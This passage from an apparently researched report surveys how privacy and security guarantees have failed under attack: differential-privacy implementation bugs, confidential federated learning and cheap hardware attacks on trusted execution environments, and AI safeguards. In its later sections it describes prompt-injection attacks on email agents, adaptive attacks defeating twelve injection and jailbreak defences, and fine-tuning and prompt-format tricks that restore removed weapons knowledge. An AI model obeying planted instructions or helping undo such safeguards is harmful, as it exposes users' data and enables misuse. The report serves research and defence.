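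Casacuberta and colleagues ran supposedly private sums on pairs of datasets that differed in one record. In one test with a claimed epsilon of 0.5, they misidentified the dataset in only 3 of 20,000 runs. If epsilon had really been 0.5 and both datasets were equally likely, even the best attacker would have made about 7,550 mistakes on average.

The contrived datasets are unlikely to arise by accident, but some systems let analysts apply their own formula to each record before the system adds up the results. An attacker can write a formula that uses people's ID numbers to turn ordinary data into such a dataset, with the target's secret determining the one value that matters. The flaws are therefore a more immediate threat to interactive systems than to one-off publications. All the libraries' maintainers indicated that they were working on repairs, many of which needed only small changes,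 such as checking in advance that a sum can't overflow.

### Training on shuffled data

The standard privacy calculation for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example has the same small, independent chance of being in each batch. Poisson sampling is awkward because the batches vary in size and the computer has to fetch examples from all over a large dataset. Most programs instead shuffle the data and split them into equal batches, then report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. The paper that introduced DP-SGD openly did the same, "for ease of analysis".

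Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the difference in privacy between shuffling and Poisson sampling can be large. Suppose each batch has three examples, the target contributes +1, and every other example contributes −1. After shuffling, the target's batch adds up to −1 and every other batch adds up to −3, so the target's batch stands out unless there is a lot of noise. With Poisson sampling, the totals vary anyway because the batches have different sizes, and the target may not be in any batch.

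Chua and colleagues derived lower bounds for a simplified version of DP-SGD. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues then measured the gap with audits in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), some of which used the noise levels and step counts of published models. They repeated the attack many times because one-run audits were not tight enough.

| Setting | Epsilon assuming Poisson sampling | Lower bound with shuffling | Source |
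|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps, noise multiplier 0.5 | Below 1.96 | 10.99 | Chua and colleagues |
| 10,000 steps, noise multiplier 1.3 | Below 0.031 | 0.26 | Chua and colleagues |
| Published classifier of places | 7.53 | 13.54 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Published CIFAR-10 classifier | 6.24 | 6.39 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Clothing pictures, batches of 100, weaker attacker | 1.0 | 3.46 | Annamalai and colleagues |
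| Clothing pictures, batches of 1,000, weaker attacker | 1.0 | 0.96 | Annamalai and colleagues |

In the first row, the factor by which one record can change a probability rises from about 7 to almost 60,000. Shuffling the data there gave hardly any more protection than leaving it unshuffled, which has an epsilon of about 10.997.

Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers. For the two published classifiers, the attacker controlled every gradient during training, which would have ruined a real model. The results still show that the published epsilons were wrong for the training procedure people used, because a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to cover the worst case. They don't show that an outsider could attack the finished classifiers.

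Faulty shuffles leak even more. Some programs form the batches and then shuffle only their order. The audit measured an epsilon of 1.0 for this version, against a claimed 0.1. Annamalai and colleagues found this mistake or a similar one in 2.6% of public repositories for non-private training, and developers may reuse that code for private training.

The direct fix is to sample the way the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical way to do this for large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. But *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale programs still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

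### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN was one of the generators that fell short of their guarantee when Stadler and colleagues attacked them. It divides the real records into separate groups and trains one "teacher" on each group to tell real records from fakes. The teachers vote on artificial records, the program adds noise to the votes, and a "student" learns from the results. The generator learns only from the student. Each person's record is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote, and a modest amount of noise can hide that change.

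Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them released by some of the method's inventors. They set epsilon to 1 and attacked a real record in a medical dataset, using only the synthetic output. All six implementations leaked more than an epsilon of 1 allows. The audit couldn't establish how much more, because even a perfect attack in a test of that size would have given a lower bound on epsilon of only about 4.7.

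The researchers found 19 privacy violations in the code. Two versions, including the inventors' first release, had no teachers, only a single network that saw all the data. In another, every teacher eventually saw every record. The first release also used `^` for powers, but in Python `^` is bitwise XOR, so `2^3` gives 1 instead of 8.

One leak also made the method look better, as happened with backpropagation clipping. The first release copied the exact proportions of the labels from the real data, without adding noise. When Ganev and colleagues removed this information, the synthetic data's usefulness fell 25% short of the published results, compared with 3% when they put it back.

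The leak in SmartNoise's version is the most puzzling. The only error Ganev and colleagues found in it makes the program overestimate epsilon, so its output should have been more private than claimed. They suggest that the leak may come from differences between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of PATE, the older method it adapts. If so, the published proof is wrong, and correcting the code won't be enough.

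They reported the problems to the developers in June 2024. By February 2025, nobody had fixed any of them, although the libraries' precise claims made repair possible. Users were downloading two of the affected libraries more than 4,500 times a month each.

### Looking inside the program

An audit of a program's output can reveal that something is wrong without showing where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) check the program's internal steps instead. Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, but forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything between those steps should be identical in both runs, so any difference means that private data have leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on them.

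The tool also compares the inputs to each noise step. Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records it passes 6 to the noise step, and with four it passes 8. The difference is 2, so the program adds only half the noise it needs.

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, even though they stopped checking each implementation at its first bug. Software from MOSTLY AI, one of the synthetic data vendors in the earlier comparison, could use its privacy budget twice on the same column and report it once, so the real epsilon was double the stated one. A classifier in Diffprivlib took its list of possible labels from the private data, so the list would reveal a rare diagnosis even if only one patient had it. SmartNoise removed extreme values from a dataset but then did its calculation on the original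 data.

Some of the bugs are minor. Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, leaked the number of records in the training data, which matters mainly for small datasets. One error in SmartNoise made a program report a higher epsilon than necessary. The tool found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP that it tested.

Cebere and colleagues stress that those clean results do not prove the code correct. The tool tests only some pairs of datasets and some paths through the code, so it can easily miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs. Output audits have the same weakness. Even if the altered digit had revealed nothing about backpropagation clipping, another picture might have exposed the flaw. When Annamalai and colleagues limited their attacker to inserting one gradient, they greatly underestimated the leakage from shuffling.

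Formal verification offers more than a clean audit, because software checks a mathematical proof that a program is private. Cebere and colleagues report that few people use such tools, because doing so usually means rewriting a program in an unfamiliar language. They recommend libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics as more practical. These libraries allow only combinations of approved operations and track sensitivity automatically.

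Verification has the same limits as any other proof. Fuzz, one of the four systems that Mironov broke, could check a program's sensitivity automatically, but it still generated its noise with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Proofs are more useful when they describe what the computer actually does. Casacuberta and colleagues found the faulty sums while writing proofs for OpenDP, whose rules require authors to account for overflow and rounding.

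Correct code doesn't protect people's data if the organisation runs different code. Cebere and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that let an organisation show, without revealing the data, that it ran a stated algorithm. Such a proof doesn't establish that the algorithm itself is private.

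## What has replaced the promise that data stay on the device?

Phone owners can't see which code Google's server runs, and Google has rebuilt its federated learning system to address this. In the new version, the training data leave the phone.

### A definition without a location

A 2019 definition of federated learning, which grew out of a Google workshop, required each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dropped that condition. Its definition lets the computation happen anywhere, but clients should control their data, which programs may use it and how those programs anonymise the results. The six researchers who proposed this included McMahan and Ramage, who wrote the 2017 announcement. The group added that calling a system federated learning "is not (and has never been) sufficient"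 to describe its privacy.

There were practical reasons for the change. Phones could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and the existing guarantees required users to trust Google. The company had launched more than thirty keyboard models with epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69, but these figures held only if its server added the noise as promised. In another Google system, the phones added the noise themselves, but too little for a meaningful guarantee.

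### From the phone to the noised model

The new system relies on *trusted execution environments*, hardware-isolated areas of a processor. The processor encrypts their memory, which should stop the machine's operator from reading it. It can also produce an *attestation*, a signed report containing a fingerprint of the software it loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the processor maker's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of a published program.

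*Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes how Google uses AMD's and Intel's versions of this hardware to train models for its phone keyboard, Gboard:

1. Google writes an *access policy*, which contains the training program and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it. It publishes the policy in a public *transparency log*.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a *key service*, which itself runs in trusted execution environments. The phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software.
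3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. Its work is then finished.
4. The key service gives decryption keys only to environments running the software that the policy names.
5. The program trains the model there, adds noise and releases only the noised results.

The log stops Google from showing a strict policy to auditors and a lenient one to a particular phone. Pasquini and colleagues had similarly defeated secure aggregation by sending one client a different model.

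The key service also records what each program has released, so that Google can't run a program repeatedly and average away the noise. If the noise in a count has a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 runs reduces it to 1. A program can therefore release a result only if the key service updates its record at the same moment. Suppose a training run releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from the state it saved after round 200 or later, but not from an earlier one. Google can't remove this restriction by erasing the record, because that would also destroy the decryption keys, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

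Another old problem is that a server could surround one real phone with simulated ones that all send zero, so that the sum is the real phone's update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) aims to let each user verify that the guarantee would hold even if every other phone were fake. Differential privacy achieves this if the program adds enough noise to hide any one phone's update without relying on other phones to contribute some of it.

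### How the two systems compare

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone sends | A model update | Encrypted training examples |
| What Google can see | Sums of updates with secure aggregation, individual updates without it | Noised results, and which uploads each round used |
| What outsiders can check | The phone's software, with substantial effort | Also the training program and the server software that handles the data |
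| Who adds the noise | Google's server, or the phones | The published program |

The new system also reaches more phones. In the old one, a phone had to be available when the server needed it and stay available until it finished training. Over 38 days, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese language model. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

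With all the data collected in advance, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly, so it needs less noise. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system used some phones as many as eight times, while the new one used no phone more than three times. For the same privacy budget, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, compared with 5.16 for the new one.

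Google then compared the English model with the one already in use, on 3.5 million phones in each group. It measured the privacy budget in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy in which a lower value of the parameter $\rho$ means more privacy. The new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215 and the old one 0.641. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months. The paper's abstract mentions better accuracy, but in this live test people typed about as fast as with the old model and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often.

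The threefold reduction in $\rho$ is a smaller improvement in epsilon. A standard conversion gives

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a delta of $10^{-10}$, which Google used for its earlier keyboard models, epsilon falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. That is a real gain, but an epsilon of 4.7 still allows one phone's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 100.

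### What the guarantee leaves to hardware and readers

Differential privacy protects only the released model, so the privacy of the uploads depends on the hardware and the key service. If those fail, the damage could be worse than in the old system, because the attacker gets the training examples without having to reconstruct them from an update. The decryption keys expire after a set period, 30 days in the paper's example, which should limit how much data an attacker can reach. But the key service has no trusted clock, and outsiders can't verify that it deletes keys on time.

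Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. This is a good argument for people who mostly worry about intruders, since a flawed chip exposes nobody until someone able to exploit it does so. People who want protection from Google can rely only on the hardware. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and Google don't collude.

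Somebody still has to read the attested program to find out whether it is private. The 2026 paper includes a sample program, meant only to illustrate the interface, that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total. If the total is 100, the program can publish anything from 90 to 110. If one more person raises the total to 101, the range becomes 91 to 111. A published value of 111 therefore reveals that the person took part, which violates a strict privacy guarantee. The program would still pass attestation, as would most of the faulty libraries that auditors have caught.

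Publication makes it possible to find such mistakes. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Google Research wrote that organisations using its approach could be "completely transparent about the privacy properties of their data processing". Such transparency would give auditors a chance to check the processing, but the 2026 paper reports no outside audit of the keyboard programs.

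Auditors don't have to understand every part of a program, though. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced a related Google analytics system that uses a language model to sort private material into categories. Tandon (2026) illustrates it with voice transcripts. The language model labels each transcript, for example as a reminder or a business meeting, and the system publishes noised counts of the labels, withholding rare ones such as "alien encounter". The language model processes one upload at a time, and the next step limits how much each upload can add to the counts. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a bad prompt makes the results useless, so the access policy doesn't need to specify the prompt.

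The strength of the privacy guarantee still depends on the unit it covers. In the 2025 version each upload was a separate unit, so protection was weaker for people who uploaded often. Tandon's 2026 slides give an epsilon of 1 per *user* for discovering labels.

### Apple and Meta

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute use similar hardware for a different job, running large language models on a server for phones too weak to run them. Each answer goes back to the user who asked, so there is no published statistic to protect with noise, and confidentiality depends on the security of the server.

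The companies differ in how much outsiders can inspect. In 2024, Eichner and colleagues noted that Apple had not published the code of its federated learning system, and that Meta's equivalent, Papaya, used trusted hardware to combine updates but didn't let outsiders verify the process. Most of these researchers work for a competitor, but anyone could check both points against what the companies had made public.

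A correct attestation can also mislead users. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary encrypted connections. The protocol checks which software is running but not which machine is running it. An attacker who has compromised one machine can therefore divert a user's connection to it while the user believes they are connected to a legitimate server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's service for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

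### Attacking the hardware with cheap parts

The promise that data never leave the phone has given way to the promise that nobody can read the data inside the chip. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their threat model in 2024, partly because such attacks "require a very high degree of sophistication". Researchers published three cheap physical attacks in the autumn of 2025.

All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit between the processor and its memory. For Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for less than 50 euros and used it to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the memory traffic. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

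The WireTap team then extended its attack to the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack works because these chips encrypt the same value at the same memory location in the same way every time, so an eavesdropper who learns which real value an encrypted one stands for can recognise it later. Intel's older design for personal computers didn't have this flaw, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted the weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

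The team extracted an attestation key from Intel machines, which let them sign a report for any software, on any computer, stating that it was running in a genuine protected environment. They also extracted a program's signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers.

A forged attestation is especially serious for a system like Google's, because the key service gives decryption keys to any machine that presents the right report. Unless the service also checks the machine's identity, an attacker with one compromised chip might be able to get the keys. None of these demonstrations targeted Google's service.

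The chip makers did not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also says physical attacks are out of scope. This is consistent with what both companies had promised, since they designed the hardware for data centres whose operators keep it physically secure. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use the hardware so that they don't have to trust the operator.

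Some services have responded by accepting only chips known to be in secure buildings. This stops outsiders from physically tampering with the chips, but not the company that owns the building, a corrupt technician or a government that can compel access.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) appeared in September 2026, the same month as Google's paper on the keyboard system. The researchers, one of whom works at Google, built an interposer from $159 of parts. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no dates, in which nobody can tell that the latest entry is missing. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device, and control of the server's software. On Intel's hardware, the team could forge attestations.

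### Attacks that need no physical access

The premise can still fail even if attackers have no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support the technology Google uses. Someone with that secret can forge a report that an outdated chip has the latest security updates. Google's sample access policy requires a minimum version of AMD's firmware, but this rule can't exclude a chip whose version report is forged. The paper on the keyboard system doesn't specify which processor generations Google accepts.

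The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two more attacks on AMD's technology. *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, presents an attack that interferes with the chip's security set-up as the server starts. In tests on one recent processor, the team could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and could also forge attestations. Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data left behind in the processor. The attackers need deep control of the server, but an untrusted operator would have that control, and the Mior team worked within AMD's own threat model.

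AMD treated these flaws as bugs. It listed fixes dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers the related firmware in November and December. Users are therefore better off when a flaw falls inside the vendor's threat model, as long as operators install the updates and the chips report their versions accurately.

No one takes such responsibility for *side channels*, such as the timing of a program or its pattern of memory use. In *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel's chips, AMD describes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises software developers to write code that avoids such leaks. Cheu and colleagues, who are software developers, wrote that their system did not yet protect against side channels.

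### Putting the cryptography back

Google's researchers expect more of these discoveries. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a May 2026 design that runs a new form of secure aggregation inside the trusted hardware, so that a compromised chip would not expose anyone's raw data.

The principle resembles the earlier example with masks. Suppose three phones hold the values 5, 2 and 4 and encrypt them by adding secret keys of 30, 12 and 45. They send 35, 14 and 49, which add up to 98. The keys add up to 87, so anyone who knows that total can recover the sum of the values, 11, but not the individual values. Small committees of phones help the server decrypt the sum with some noise included. If the noise changes the key total from 87 to 86, the server gets 12 instead of 11. The real protocol uses lattice-based encryption, which is much harder to break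 than this addition.

Each phone sends its data in a single message, whereas the older protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. The server never decrypts an individual value, even inside the protected hardware, so someone who breaks into the chip finds only encrypted contributions and a noised total. The server uses the hardware to prove that it is running the published protocol. Gascón and Raykova conclude that confidentiality "no longer relies entirely on hardware protection".

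The first planned use is in Android's SafetyCore, which helps phones detect unwanted content. Google wants to measure how well the detectors work without seeing what they flagged. This requires only sums, and the researchers are still looking for ways to support other computations. The keyboard system must decrypt people's training examples before it can learn from them, so its users still depend on the chip.

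## How have structural safety measures for AI models and agents fared under attack?

Developers of AI models make claims of the same form as the privacy claims, but about different harms, such as a hijacked assistant or help with a biological weapon.

| Measure | Structural property | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | The system keeps the user's request apart from text written by strangers | Strangers can't hijack the assistant |
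| Removing dangerous knowledge | The model never learned certain facts, or has lost them | People can't misuse the model, even if they alter it |
| Isolation | The model has no connection to outside systems | Nothing it does in a test can harm outsiders |
| Non-agentic design | The model answers questions and has no goals | It won't act against people's interests |

Researchers have attacked many versions of the first two measures. Isolation has failed mostly through accidents, and the safety claim for non-agentic AI is still largely untested.

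### Instructions hidden in data

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read and send email. The model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, planting instructions in text that an agent will read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells someone's assistant to forward all their messages to a third party.

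Many defences try to make the model itself treat instructions and data differently. Meta SecAlign, for example, is a model trained on examples of injections to ignore them. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded only 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and were not designed to defeat Meta SecAlign.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign and 11 other defences. Some of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. The automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to propose better ones.

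| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | 100% |
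| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

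The attack success rates aren't comparable between defences, because the researchers mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark. But most of the 12 defences had originally reported rates near zero, and the new rates show that those results were weak evidence of robustness.

The defences that relied on training failed for much the same reason as early defences against adversarial examples. Their developers trained the models on a fixed set of attacks, and new attacks did not resemble those in the set. The title of the MELON paper calls the method a "provable defense". MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run, but the search often defeated it by chance, without using knowledge of its design.

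Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack agents in 40 challenges. Together, the contestants beat every challenge. On a subset of the scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. A developer who runs only automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

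These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. The automated search had access to the filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback, although they could first practise on their own copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters usefully block unsophisticated attacks, but object to treating a filter as if it solved the problem.

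### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates instructions from data in ordinary software outside the model, so the model doesn't have to recognise an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on extending CaMeL, describes the original system's main parts: a planning model that can't read untrusted text, a "quarantined" model that can read it but has no tools, and an interpreter that runs the plan.

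Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the budget to the address in Dana's latest email.

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program, which amounts to the following:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Dana")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
budget  = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
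3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address, which keeps a tag showing that it came from the email. It then fetches the budget, whose tag lists who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. The policy is a small piece of code that examines the planned action, the values it would use and their tags, and then allows or blocks the action. The system can also ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot explains.

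Suppose an attacker has added a line to the email telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The line may well affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does so. The attacker could instead write that Dana's address has changed. The quarantined model can then return the wrong address, because the program uses it to find one. The policy then has to block the message, for example by refusing to send the budget to anyone who isn't on its list of permitted readers.

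*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design mathematically and proves *noninterference*, which means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted text, everything marked as trusted comes out the same. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison between two datasets but allows a limited difference. In the paper's email example, the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it, so a policy can treat it as suspect.

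CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is, so adaptive attacks should affect it much less than they affected the 12 defences. However, Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, and their team included five of its ten authors. Better evidence comes from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks. Two sets of attacks succeeded 50% and 35% of the time against an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence. Neither set succeeded more than 6.4% of the time in any of nine combinations of a language model with either CaMeL or DRIFT, a defence that isolates injections and enforces rules.

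### What CaMeL costs and leaves uncovered

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The size of this drop depends heavily on the model. In the nine combinations from *AutoDojo*, agents completed between 26% and 67% of tasks when not under attack.

Some tasks fail because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can look at a calendar entry and find the date, but CaMeL's planner has to know the entry's format in advance, and the standard tool descriptions don't include it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages, had to add the format to every tool description to get reasonable results. The paper treats this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. CaMeL is also slow, because a task can involve writing a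 program, correcting its errors and calling the quarantined model several times. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

Other tasks are impossible by design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests, the planner can't write the program, because the instructions are in the untrusted text. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, an essay on a personal research site, calls this the "data requires action" failure. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who deliberately give up agents' ability to solve arbitrary tasks in exchange for better security.

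CaMeL also doesn't check whether an email's contents are true. If the user asks for a summary, an attacker can still make the quarantined model write a false one, and the user may act on it. The protection against a changed address is only as good as the policy somebody writes. If the policy often requires confirmation, the user may start approving everything without reading it.

The proof also has to match the software, as it does for differential privacy. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features inherited from Python, such as its error handling, make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, an error that occurs only when a private value is "yes" could reveal that value to someone who sees the program stop. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that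 such side channels remain a risk.

### Removing knowledge from downloadable models

CaMeL works only if the developer controls the software around the model. Some companies release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, train further and run without any filter. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, easily removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Researchers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, an approach called *unlearning*, and to make the removal hard to reverse. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful material looks like random noise. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

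*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original tests on the released models. RepNoise's developers had run each fine-tuning attack with the training examples in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the training speeds tested, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

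Qi and colleagues did the same with TAR. They measured its knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on topics related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The protected model scored about 25% on the biology questions. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the original model's score.

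The reported results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not false, but an attacker needs only one success and can try as often as necessary. TAR's developers had tested 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps. The published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims only "hundreds of steps".

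Part of TAR's protection came from making the first steps of retraining unstable, and ordinary adjustments to the training settings avoided that instability. The knowledge was also still in the model. Qi and colleagues raised the first released version's score from 25% to over 45% without retraining, by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format.

TAR's developers independently released a second version that fixed this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects. On one set, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

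Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims about such safeguards, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. A model that stays safe when a well-meaning company fine-tunes it on harmless data would be useful too, even if a determined attacker could still break it.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked versions of TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. Both defences are meant to stop people from teaching a model harmful behaviour, and SEAM does this by making the model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. But a model has usually learned a lot of harmful information before anyone adds the safeguard, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing.

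On one benchmark, Kuo and colleagues' attacks raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for SEAM, from 5% to 26% for TAR, and from 13% to 85% for a model with only ordinary refusal training. TAR therefore gave some protection on this benchmark, although the attacks reached 62% against it on another. The highest figures come from trying up to 96 versions of an attack on each request, but an attacker who chose ten versions in advance did about 85% as well on average. Their repair reduced the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

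### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch on filtered data. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
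2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

This used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. One version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models knew much less than an unfiltered one about topics related to biological weapons, with no apparent loss of other abilities. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the answers.

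They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two specialised processors. The filtered models resisted this, whereas attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

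O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps "is not a very large amount". They expect a shortage of good training material to be an attacker's main obstacle, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only relatively harmless information. Nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

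An attacker can also get around filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail these questions even with the abstract, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

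Defenders of filtering can reply that someone who has already found the right document gains little from a model that repeats it. This holds for facts that a novice can look up and use, but less so if the model can explain a difficult paper or combine several. The study used small models, so its results don't establish how well a much more capable one would do this. A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given could even help a company that keeps the model on its own servers, because the company could give trusted scientists a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

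Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but can learn to be rude from almost any text.

### Keeping a model off the internet

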